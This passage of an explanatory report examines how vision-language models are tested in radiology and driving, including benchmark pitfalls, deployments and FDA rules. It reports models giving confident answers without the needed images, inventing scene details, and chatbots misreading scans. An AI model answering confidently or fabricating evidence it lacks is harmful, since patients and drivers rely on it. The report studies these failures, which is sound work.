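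Balancing the cases prevents this trick, but makes the test less like a clinic, where most patients may not have the finding. Suppose that a model detects 90% of patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who do not. In a balanced test, nine out of ten of its alarms are right. If only 1% of patients have the disease, then among 10,000 patients it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990. Only

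90 ÷ (90 + 990) = 8.3%

of its alarms are then right, although the model is exactly as good as before. An organisation therefore has to know how common the disease is among its own patients before it can use a benchmark score.

Training specifically for radiology may help more. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built to draft radiology reports. Its developer tested competing models on mock papers for the exam that qualifies radiologists in the United Kingdom. The general-purpose models and MedGemma failed all 70 papers in the exam's old format and all 16 in the new one. The developer attributes its own model's advantage to radiology-specific training. However, it benefits from this conclusion, and its own radiologists checked the pass marks, so an outside test would be more convincing.

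Gu and colleagues provide some independent support in a comparison of how well models write chest X-ray reports. They scored each report by how closely its findings matched a radiologist's. MedVersa, a specialist medical model, scored 0.273, while GPT-5 scored 0.140 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.153. GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4o on the multiple-choice benchmarks did not carry over to report writing, which is much closer to a radiologist's daily work.

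### How do the models compare with radiologists?

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built a test called Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) from cases that radiologists find difficult. The first version has 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, which the lab keeps private. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports these results.

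| Who took the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, through its API | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, through the website | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |

In one case, GPT-5 failed to find the appendix on a scan and wavered between two other bowel diseases, while Gemini 3 Pro found the appendix, described its swollen wall, ruled out similar conditions and correctly diagnosed appendicitis. The improvement came only about two months after the lab's first tests.

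The title's claim that Gemini surpassed the trainees is based on a difference of three cases out of 50. The API result is an average of three runs, which ranged from 26 to 30 cases, so the advantage is plausible but small. The gap between Gemini and the experts is much too large to be due to chance. Because the lab chose hard cases, these percentages don't measure how often a model or a doctor errs on an ordinary scan.

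#### Confidence and "I don't know"

RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and also tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each of the 16 models had to rate its confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". When a model answers with high confidence, it earns full points if it is right and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero.

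If a model puts s points at stake and has a probability p of being right, it can expect to gain

p × s − (1 − p) × s = (2p − 1) × s

The average score is positive only if p is above 50%. A model that is right 40% of the time but always sounds certain would lose points on average and would score higher by not answering, whereas an ordinary accuracy score would reward it for guessing.

Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, close to the experts, but did not have the highest confidence-weighted score. Much of the remaining gap between the best models and the radiologists therefore comes from how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases it should pass to a person.

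The lab's team found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. This was especially true of open-weight and medical models, which tried nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence. Medical training does not seem to have made models more cautious.

Doctors also misjudge their own reliability. Gueta (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), reports on research from the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam hospital in which medical professionals diagnosed difficult X-rays correctly only about 37% of the time but remained very confident. Overconfidence alone therefore does not prove that a model is worse than a doctor. RadLE 2.0 is informative because it scored models and doctors the same way.

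A hospital could try to use only the answers a model is confident about. However, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that uncertainty estimates in clinical VLMs were "neither uniformly reliable nor uniformly broken". Their failures were systematic, so a method that works for one kind of question may fail consistently on another.

#### Other comparisons point in both directions

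Models have matched experts on some tests. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) publishes a "Case of the Day" with questions for its members. In a study in *Radiology*, the best model matched expert radiologists on these questions (Morton, *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*). This was in August 2025, a month before GPT-5 scored 30% on RadLE.

The choice of cases could explain much of this contradiction. A teaching case usually contains a clear clue for the reader to find, while the CRASH Lab looked for cases that separate experts from novices. An organisation could give very different impressions of the same generation of models depending on which result it quoted.

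At the other extreme, *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven recent systems, including ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol, on 32 unusual cases from real patients. Experts graded the answers. ChatGPT passed 5 cases (15.6%), the lowest score, and the best systems passed 8 (25.0%), although a surgical trainee should be able to handle material at this level. The differences between systems could be due to chance, so the test can be used to judge the group as a whole but not to rank the systems.

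*ClinEdge* also found that the multiple-choice questions hardly separated the systems. Six of the seven got 2 of the 11 right. The systems differed more on cases where they had to write their own diagnoses, which is closer to what a doctor does, and experts graded the quality.

### Results that newer models may have overtaken

Gu and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and the brain scan study used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The RadLE 2.0 and *ClinEdge* results are more recent, but they also predate the releases of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The best score on the first RadLE test rose from 30% to 57% in two months, so any of the accuracy figures for individual models may be too low for current models. Models may also now change or invent diagnoses less often.

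However, a more capable model can be less cautious. When Gu and colleagues removed images that a question needed, GPT-4o mostly refused to answer, while the newer and more accurate GPT-5 guessed. The Decoder reports a similar contrast among later models. Meta almost halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false answers by having it decline to answer more often, but xAI's Grok 4.5 gives more false answers than its predecessor because it has more knowledge and is also more confident when it is wrong. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the missing-evidence tests on each new model.

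The studies' findings about the questions will last longer. People will still be able to answer most of the JAMA questions from the text, and the NEJM answer options will still contain clues. A score of 95% on JAMA by a new model would be little evidence of better vision, because GPT-5 already scored 82.9% without any images.

### Beating doctors on simulated cases

The most prominent result in favour of medical AI in 2026 comes from Microsoft, whose researchers also wrote *The Illusion of Readiness*. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. It is a harness that makes a language model play a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses.

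On very difficult cases from NEJM, MAI-DxO made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Uncertainty about the scoring is unlikely to explain such large gaps, and the emergency cases show that the system's advantage is not limited to rare conditions.

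Ifeng's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that the study did not include specialists or teams from several departments, who would usually handle cases as complex as those from NEJM. The Chinese news site also notes that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, with Microsoft's harness adding to it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 worked best. Not all news reports omitted that the doctors were generalists. Revell's (2026) headline was *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*.

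The doctors' score also depends on the test conditions, much as a model's score depends on its harness. In an earlier version of the study, in 2025, generalists had to work without reference materials and averaged only 20%. Access to references may not be the only reason for the rise to 36%.

#### Did the system read the images?

The 83% is probably not evidence about reading images. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* turned 304 NEJM cases into step-by-step consultations. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and must ask for all other findings from the gatekeeper, a second language model that has the full case.

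If MAI-DxO orders a CT scan and the gatekeeper replies that it shows a 3 cm mass in the left lung, someone has already found the mass, measured it and recognised that it matters. MAI-DxO then has to work out what the mass might be and what to ask next, which is difficult and valuable but comes after the radiologist's work. The published design does not rule out that some cases also supplied images, so it is unclear exactly how much vision contributed.

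Khoramfar and colleagues cite a study by Han and colleagues that tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on chest imaging quizzes and separated identifying findings from diagnosing based on them. The models diagnosed well from text but had trouble finding things in the images. This would explain why Microsoft's result was much stronger than the results on scans. A hospital that gives such a system a radiologist's written report therefore needs different evidence from one that gives it the scan itself.

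Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used records of real patients. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center compared an OpenAI reasoning model with doctors at three points in emergency care, from arrival to admission. The model matched and often outperformed the doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Real records avoid the main weakness of simulated cases, which are tidied up before the model is given them. But the study measured judgement about the patient as a whole, so it does not show whether a model can read that patient's scan.

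A correct diagnosis in a simulation or from old records does not show that patients would recover more often. A system might find the right disease but order a harmful test first, or give its answer too late to change the treatment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation estimated the cost of tests but did not show how patients would fare. Microsoft plans to study the system in a hospital.

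## Do driving models decide from what the camera shows?

People can often answer a driving question sensibly without seeing the picture. Someone asked only "Should the driver slow down for the crossing in this fog?" can say yes and will usually be right. Researchers have therefore tested driving models by degrading the images, removing them, or withholding the part that matters, much as others tested medical models. Many models still gave plausible answers. However, most of the models tested were small and only answered questions, whereas the systems now on the road combine a VLM with other sensors or use one trained to control the car.

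### What a VLM does in a driving system

A VLM's simplest role is to answer questions about the scene. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows one answering whether a car may park in a certain spot at 4 pm on a Wednesday. A VLM can also explain a decision, for instance that the car braked for a cyclist.

Other VLMs help to drive. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) mentions DriveVLM and Wayve's LINGO-2. DriveVLM proposes a rough path, which a conventional planner then refines. LINGO-2, which Wayve has tested on public roads, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) explains that a VLA model turns its interpretation of the input into actions, whereas an ordinary VLM only interprets.

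A VLM's wrong answer to a passenger's question may do no harm, but a wrong steering command moves the car. If the VLM proposes a path instead, an error does harm only if the planner and any other checks accept it, and they catch some errors more easily than others. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can detect a wall that the VLM overlooked, but not that the VLM misread a sign and chose a path the wrong way down an empty one-way street.

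An explanation can make a decision seem sound even if the stated reasons played no part in it. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether the reasons matter in driving VLMs that write out their reasoning before planning a path. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing the data about the car's own motion and navigation route lowered them a great deal.

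### DriveBench: the same answers without the picture

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark built from DriveLM, an existing set of questions about recorded drives. DriveBench has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. The questions cover what other road users are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do, and how it will move.

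The researchers tested 12 VLMs in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, motion blur and camera failure, and text alone, with a black image as the input. GPT-3.5 graded the answers and explanations out of 100. On questions about what the car should do, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones. People did much worse when the images were corrupted, so the corruptions had hidden useful information.

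The graders gave credit for good explanations, so Xie and colleagues also measured plain accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. In the table, the percentage before each arrow is accuracy with clean images, and the percentage after it is accuracy with black images. People saw only the clean images in this comparison.

| | What is the other road user doing? (3 options) | How will the car move? (4 options) |
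|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 59.5 | 25.5 → 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 36.5 → 40.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 → 56.5 | 30.0 → 23.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 → 23.5 | 23.0 → 36.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 → 34.5 | 33.5 → 24.0 |

On the questions about other road users, GPT-4o did far better than chance (33%) without the image. The question text names the camera and the object's position in the image, which is often enough to guess how the object is moving. These clues were not enough for Qwen2-VL-72B, which lost 36.5 points without the image, or for LLaVA-NeXT, which lost 20.5.

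The results on the car's own movement are weaker evidence. GPT-4o already scored at chance level with the picture, so blacking out the picture could not be expected to lower its score.

#### How skewed answers and weak metrics hid the problem

In DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about the car's movement, the right answer was "going straight" 78.6% of the time. A model could get that score by always giving that answer, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced the questions for DriveBench. One model they tested, LLaVA-1.5, did this, answering "going ahead" under every kind of image corruption.

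Many benchmarks score open-ended answers by how many words they share with a reference answer. "Brake for the pedestrian on the left" and "brake for the pedestrian on the right" share almost all their words, but confusing them could make a car hit someone. The DriveLM model scored misleadingly well on such measures because its developers had trained it on this answer format, and it had learned how the answers should look.

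Language models are better graders, especially when given detailed criteria and facts about the scene, but they can still reward generic advice like "keep a safe distance". *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) replaced the official grader of another driving question set, which it found lenient and inconsistent.

#### Models can notice a bad image

When Xie and colleagues asked directly what was wrong with an image, Qwen2-VL-7B named the right weather corruption 76.7% of the time. Most models did not mention such problems unless asked. When the question named the corruption, many of them answered more often that they could not tell, and their accuracy fell. GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images dropped by 13 points. As with its refusals on medical questions, the lower score may reflect safer behaviour.

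Some of the models' resilience was real. In one dark scene, GPT-4o recognised the poor light and still found the bus and the pedestrian.

### Changed weather and reworded questions

DriveBench tested models that are now old. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, November 2026) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 520 images and 26,788 yes/no question-answer pairs about bad weather and junctions.

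Models with the same accuracy could behave very differently. PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7% on the weather questions. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no. SmolVLM got 85.8% right when the answer was no, but only 43.8% when it was yes, so it would often miss a hazard or a needed precaution. Moondream tended to answer yes instead, and scored 36.6% on clear-day scenes, where many precautions are unnecessary.

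When the researchers replaced the image with a blank one, the models often still gave confident driving advice but sometimes refused. Some explanations for wrong answers, with or without an image, relied on general safety advice or made-up details, such as a wet road.

Gangisetty and colleagues also added fog, rain or snow to 24 clear scenes. Moondream changed its answer in 13% of cases and PaliGemma in 39%, with the other models in between. The researchers consider these rates too low. But the right answer to a question about a traffic light may well be the same in the rain, and the measure counts every change, including changes from right to wrong. Counting only the questions whose right answer had changed would be more informative.

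When a weather question was reworded without changing its meaning, the models gave the same answer 79% to 87% of the time. On negated questions, such as whether the driver should *not* stop, five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, where guessing would give 50%. The sixth, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 73%. The wording of the questions may partly explain the low scores, because a plain "no" to a negated question is ambiguous in everyday English. The weakness matters more for a car that takes spoken instructions than for one that only plans a path.

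At junctions, the models were better at recognising things than at judging danger. They answered 78% to 87% of the perception questions correctly, but only 34% to 81% of the hazard questions. InternVL3-8B scored the 81%, so even a small open model can do fairly well on hazard questions.

### Does the model know when it has not seen enough?

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) introduces DriveAnswer, a benchmark that tests whether models recognize when clear images don't contain enough information to answer a question. Each of its 20,151 questions comes in two versions. In one, the model gets all the images it needs. In the other, the researchers withhold something essential, such as the earlier frames that would show whether a car is moving, but leave the remaining images just as sharp. The model should then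 decline to answer.

The table shows the results for 2,830 test questions, in per cent. For the last column, the model must also mark where all the evidence is in the images.

| Model | Right with the evidence | Declined without it | Both | Both, and located the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3 | 69.5 | 44.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 7.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4 | 44.1 | 13.7 | 0.0 |
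| Molmo2-ER | 53.6 | 41.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5 | 29.3 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

Some of the drop to the "both" column is simple arithmetic. If Gemma's success on one version of a question had nothing to do with its success on the other, it would manage both for

0.673 × 0.695 = 46.8%

of the questions, close to the 44.4% it achieved. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the same calculation gives 27.0%, well above its actual 17.4%. Qwen therefore tended to answer without the evidence on just those questions that it got right with it. This was most extreme for questions about movement. It got 83.2% of them right with the evidence, but handled both versions correctly for only 1.1%.

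We can infer little about driving from the zeros in the last column. Those three models could hardly mark any object's position accurately, so they would have failed this requirement whatever evidence they had used.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that training can largely fix the problem on this benchmark. After they trained Gemma on pairs of this kind, it handled both versions correctly for 81.2% of the questions, and it answered without the evidence in 0.4% of cases, down from 30.4%. Its accuracy with the evidence rose to 81.5%, so the training did not make it decline too often. Additional training in locating the evidence raised the share in the last column from 42.8% to 62.4%.

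The training and test questions came from different scenes in the same collection of drives, and the researchers withheld evidence in the same ways for both. Gemma may therefore have learned to recognise these particular kinds of missing evidence. When evidence is missing, a car still has to slow down, rely on another sensor or hand over to a person, and DriveAnswer's main test does not cover that choice.

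### Do small open models represent deployed ones?

The models in the two November studies have at most 12 billion parameters, and most are general-purpose. Companies train their driving models on large amounts of their own data and often add other sensors, so the percentages above may not apply to deployed systems.

A car's computer has to respond quickly, so tests of small models can still be relevant to driving. For this reason, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, chose models with no more than 10 billion parameters for *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. Their selection includes Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA model that Nvidia designed for driving.

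The team added glare, fog, motion blur and lens smears to the images. On questions from French driving theory tests, Alpamayo scored 45.5% with clean images and between 44.3% and 45.5% with degraded ones. On questions about objects and their positions, its score fell from 50.0% to between 43.6% and 47.4%. Glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on the same questions from 42.1% to 29.5%. These drops are evidence that the models use the images.

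Qwen's confidence stayed about the same when glare reduced its accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% with clean images (42.1 + 49.5) and 93% with glare (29.5 + 63.4). Software that relied on this confidence to detect a blinded camera would have failed to detect the glare.

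### Why driving tests rank systems differently

Question answering tests what a model can state about a scene. Open-loop path prediction compares the path a model plans with the one a human driver took in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions change what it sees next.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven planners, none of which is a VLM. UniAD's paths were the closest to the human ones, with an average error of 0.73, but its closed-loop driving score of 37.7 was the second worst. Hydra-NeXt had a larger error, 0.92, and the best driving score, 65.9. The paper also cites a study in which a simple network matched the best open-loop results using only the car's speed and acceleration. It needed no understanding of the scene, much as a text-only model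 can top a benchmark of X-ray questions without access to the images.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for such disagreements:

- In a recording, the car is always where the human driver put it. In a closed-loop test, a small steering error puts the car somewhere slightly different, where the next error may be larger.
- Open-loop tests often penalise a safe alternative, such as passing an obstacle on the other side.
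- Other road users in a recording do not react to what the system does.
- Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator, on chance, and on the software that turns a path into steering and braking.

Better open-loop measures reduce the gap. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a planned path on whether it avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress. Across eight planners, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving scores. Still, SafeDrive, which had the best results for avoiding collisions, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalises slow driving.

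A closed-loop score is not a pure measure of safety either. On Bench2Drive, the test that Wang and colleagues used, the score for a route is

route completion × penalty × penalty × …

with one penalty for each offence. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian gets 100 × 0.5 = 50. Under one version of the rules, a car that completes it without hitting anyone but drives too slowly twice gets 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49.

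#### Question scores and driving scores for VLMs

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 open VLMs on answering questions and then on driving in 100 simulated scenarios. Models that answered the questions better tended to drive better. The rank correlation between question-answering and driving performance was 0.66 for questions about a single moment, 0.60 for questions that combine several views or moments, and 0.42 for questions about what happens next.

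ReasonDrive was an exception, ranking 12th on the questions but 4th in driving. It was poor at counting objects and judging distances, but better than any other model at predicting what other road users would do, which may have helped it drive. The lower driving ranks mean little, because nine models scored below 1.3, while the best scored 12.6.

Training a model to answer questions can still improve its driving. After the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the types of question it answered worst, its driving score rose from 0.9 to 8.0 without any training in the simulator.

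### How well do VLMs drive in closed-loop tests?

VLMs trained to drive do much better. The best driving VLM in *Bench2ADVLM* (2025) completed 13% of its routes successfully. SimLingo, a VLA model, reached a driving score of 85.9 on Bench2Drive, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). That is close to the best score in Wang and colleagues' comparison, 89.2, but they list SimLingo as completing only 67% of routes without any offence.

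Safe driving does not prove that the language part of a driving model works. *Language2Drive* (2026) gave models two different instructions for the same situation and counted a success only if they carried out both. In one set of simulations, Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety score and a driving score of 97.2, but it did not carry out both instructions for any situation. For example, when told to change lanes, it kept driving safely in its own lane.

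Ramabadran and colleagues connected four general-purpose models to a Toyota Corolla in a car park, with a safety driver on board. The models received camera images and had to follow a 127-metre course between cones at no more than 3.5 metres per second. The car kept moving while they generated their responses. GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, in 4 minutes and 44 seconds. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45% of the course at best, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first corner.

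The instructions didn't include the cones' positions, so Astra must have used the images, though it could also draw on its memory of its first attempt. The other models sometimes misread which side of a line of cones they should be on, or acted on an outdated image. A teenager could finish the course in well under a minute, so this is an early sign of ability and far from a driving test.

### Which cars have a VLM inside?

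Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented case. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model with two parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a VLM interprets rare or complicated scenes from the cameras. Waymo trained the VLM using Google's Gemini and its own driving data. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo published this description after deadly incidents involving pets.

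The fast part of Waymo's system handles moments when something suddenly appears from behind a parked car. "Milliseconds really matter," Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The personal write-up *Waymo AI* by bengravell adds that a separate safety validator checks the onboard model's output. An error by Waymo's VLM can therefore cause a crash only if other components fail to catch it.

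By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver would have over the same distance in the same cities, depending on whether it counts crashes with airbag deployment, any injury or serious injury. These self-reported figures describe the whole vehicle, so they don't measure how much the VLM helps or harms safety.

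Other companies, including Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, rely more on a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that it had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, but it also has a great deal of experience.

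The Chinese carmaker XPeng puts a VLA model in cars that private customers drive. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the full rollout of the second generation began on 22 September 2026. The system is driver assistance, so a person has to supervise it. XPeng has tested it in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July and plans the first international deliveries for the first half of 2027, according to Ifeng's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026).

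XPeng's published evidence is much thinner than Waymo's. The company says that drivers took over 28% less often per 100 kilometres on small roads after it introduced a lighter version of its model in September (Ifeng's *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA蒸馏版12月首批推送双Orin-X车型* (2026)). Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether takeovers fell from 10 to about 7 or from 1 to about 0.7. Drivers may also take over less often because they trust the system more, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

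XPeng is bringing a version of its second-generation VLA model to older cars with Nvidia's Orin-X chips, starting in December. Sia (2026), in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, reports that the company adapted the model to run on these chips in real time. It did this by training a smaller model to imitate the large one. The smaller model may fail in situations that the large one handles, so it needs its own tests.

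The closed-loop studies above tested research models and Nvidia's Alpamayo, but not the production software of Waymo or XPeng. Neither company's figures separate the VLM's effect from that of the rest of the car. A developer could measure this effect by running the same simulated situations with and without the VLM. Waymo (2026) reports that its software already drives billions of miles in simulation, so it has the means to do this.

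## How does an inflated score lead to premature deployment?

Waymo and XPeng built their VLMs into driving products, which authorities can examine. But someone who asks a chatbot to read an X-ray is using a general product that no regulator has approved for that purpose, and the clearest examples of doubtful claims reaching patients come from such chatbots. There is no documented case of anyone deploying a model because it did well on a visual puzzle.

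### From a developer's claim to a patient's scan

In January 2026, Elon Musk reposted a video in which he tells people to upload X-rays or MRI scans to Grok, his company's chatbot, because "it will give you a medical diagnosis". He also says he has seen cases where Grok did better than doctors (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk asked people to upload their medical data to X*).

A few impressive cases are weak evidence of how often Grok is right. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2025, Grok 4 scored 12% on the hard cases of the first RadLE test, compared with 83% for radiologists. xAI has since replaced the model, but the result does not support a general claim that Grok can match doctors. Rogelberg also mentions a study of 35,711 brain MRI slices in which Grok was better at detecting disease than Gemini and GPT-4o, but outperforming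 two other chatbots does not show that Grok is good enough to diagnose patients.

The press repeated the claim. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Urges Everyone to 'Try' Grok* quotes Musk as saying he has "not seen it be wrong yet". The headline attributes the comparison with doctors to Musk, but the line below it states without attribution that "Grok shows promise in medical analysis", and names privacy as the remaining concern.

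Musk had made a similar appeal in 2024. Georgetown Law's *Musk's Grok AI Faces Risks Over Unlicensed Medical and Legal Claims* reports that his post had at least 41 million views and that many users seemed to have submitted medical information in reply. Some users said Grok had correctly identified breast cancer. Doctors who looked at other answers found that it had mistaken a textbook case of tuberculosis for a spinal problem, and a mammogram of a harmless cyst for an image of testicles.

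Professionals use chatbots for scans too. Datta and colleagues surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found widespread use for discussing cases and for first interpretations of difficult scans. The sample is tiny, and the reports of patients trusting a chatbot over a doctor are anecdotal. Surveys by the health research organisation KFF are much larger, but they cover health information in general and do not show how many people upload scans. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 32% of US adults said they had used AI for health information in the past year.

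Tanatarova also quotes a dentist, Andrew Elnazir, whose patients arrive worried about expensive treatment because a chatbot has misread a photo of their teeth. A chatbot may mistake a stain for a cavity. Elnazir could correct the mistake because these patients came to see him, but a patient wrongly told that their teeth are healthy may never make an appointment.

### Has a puzzle score ever led to a deployment?

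There is no public record of a hospital, carmaker or regulator approving a system because of its score on ARC or another visual puzzle, so the claim that puzzle scores lead to premature deployment is a hypothesis. Such a case could still exist, because purchasing decisions are often confidential.

An inflated puzzle score would most plausibly lead to premature deployment indirectly. The score may add to a model's general reputation for reasoning, and someone may then trust the model to read a medical scan without remembering where that reputation came from. Researchers could test this by describing the same medical product to two groups of hospital managers, telling only one group the underlying model's puzzle score, and asking both how much evidence they would want before buying the product.

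For medical benchmarks, the first step from an inflated score to premature deployment is better documented. Datta and colleagues write that developers often advertise "expert-level" ability based on clean datasets that mostly contain common diseases with obvious signs. They built RadLE partly in response to such claims. Their account is evidence of how companies promote their models, but it does not show that a particular hospital relied on the promotion.

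Inflated expectations can also arise without a benchmark. Musk, for example, supported his claim with individual cases, so fixing every benchmark would not have prevented it.

### Why chatbots can read scans without approval

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for uses such as diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but commercial chatbots don't currently fall under its authority, as MedTech Dive reported in September 2026.

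OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, is a borderline case for regulation as a medical device. Users can connect their medical records and ask about test results, but OpenAI states that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer should not settle the question. The FDA may also consider how a product is designed and how its maker knows people use it. They argue that if OpenAI knows people ask for diagnoses and does not prevent it, diagnosis is part of the intended use.

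This argument could apply to many other products, including search engines. People use search engines to diagnose themselves, and the makers know it, but few would call a search engine a medical device. Martin and Peile respond that a chatbot tailors its reply to the user's own records, which makes the reply look like an individual medical opinion. The case for treating Grok as a medical device seems simpler, because Musk has told people directly that it will give them a diagnosis. The FDA has not adopted either argument.

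European law also depends on the maker's intent. According to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a general AI tool does not become a medical device just because it is suitable for medical use or someone uses it that way. A tool that a company offers for producing diagnoses from patient data needs certification. In both places, two products could therefore run on the same model and give the same answer about the same scan, yet only one would need to pass a review.

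Without a review before deployment, scrutiny comes after people have been hurt or say they have. A Florida man is suing OpenAI, saying ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. A Seattle family is suing over the death of a woman with epilepsy who had reduced her medication. Eight states have also sued the company, partly over dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These are allegations, and the two individual cases concern medical advice in general, with no sign of a misread scan.

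Tanatarova reports that researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten specialised AI apps that check photos for skin cancer, and none met the benchmarks for accuracy. People can use these apps as they would a VLM, by taking a photo and acting on the answer, though the apps may not be VLMs.

### What an FDA clearance means

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market by comparing their intended use, technology and test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). If the FDA agrees, it clears the product for sale.

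A 510(k) clearance usually does not require clinical trials of safety and effectiveness, as Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) points out. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which does require clinical evidence. FDA clearance is therefore good evidence that someone outside the company has examined a product for a particular use, but it doesn't mean that patients do better when doctors use the product.

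DeepHealth's Chest XRay received a 510(k) clearance in September 2026. It is one of the first cleared chest X-ray products built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The software marks four kinds of suspected abnormalities, including nodules and problems in the space around the lungs (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). It is cleared for use alongside a radiologist's own reading (Hall, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, 2026).

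The clearance covers only the finished product and its stated use, although the foundation model may be able to do much more and DeepHealth plans to build further functions on it. A hospital could not infer from the clearance that the same model writes good reports or would detect a broken rib.

### What a Breakthrough designation means

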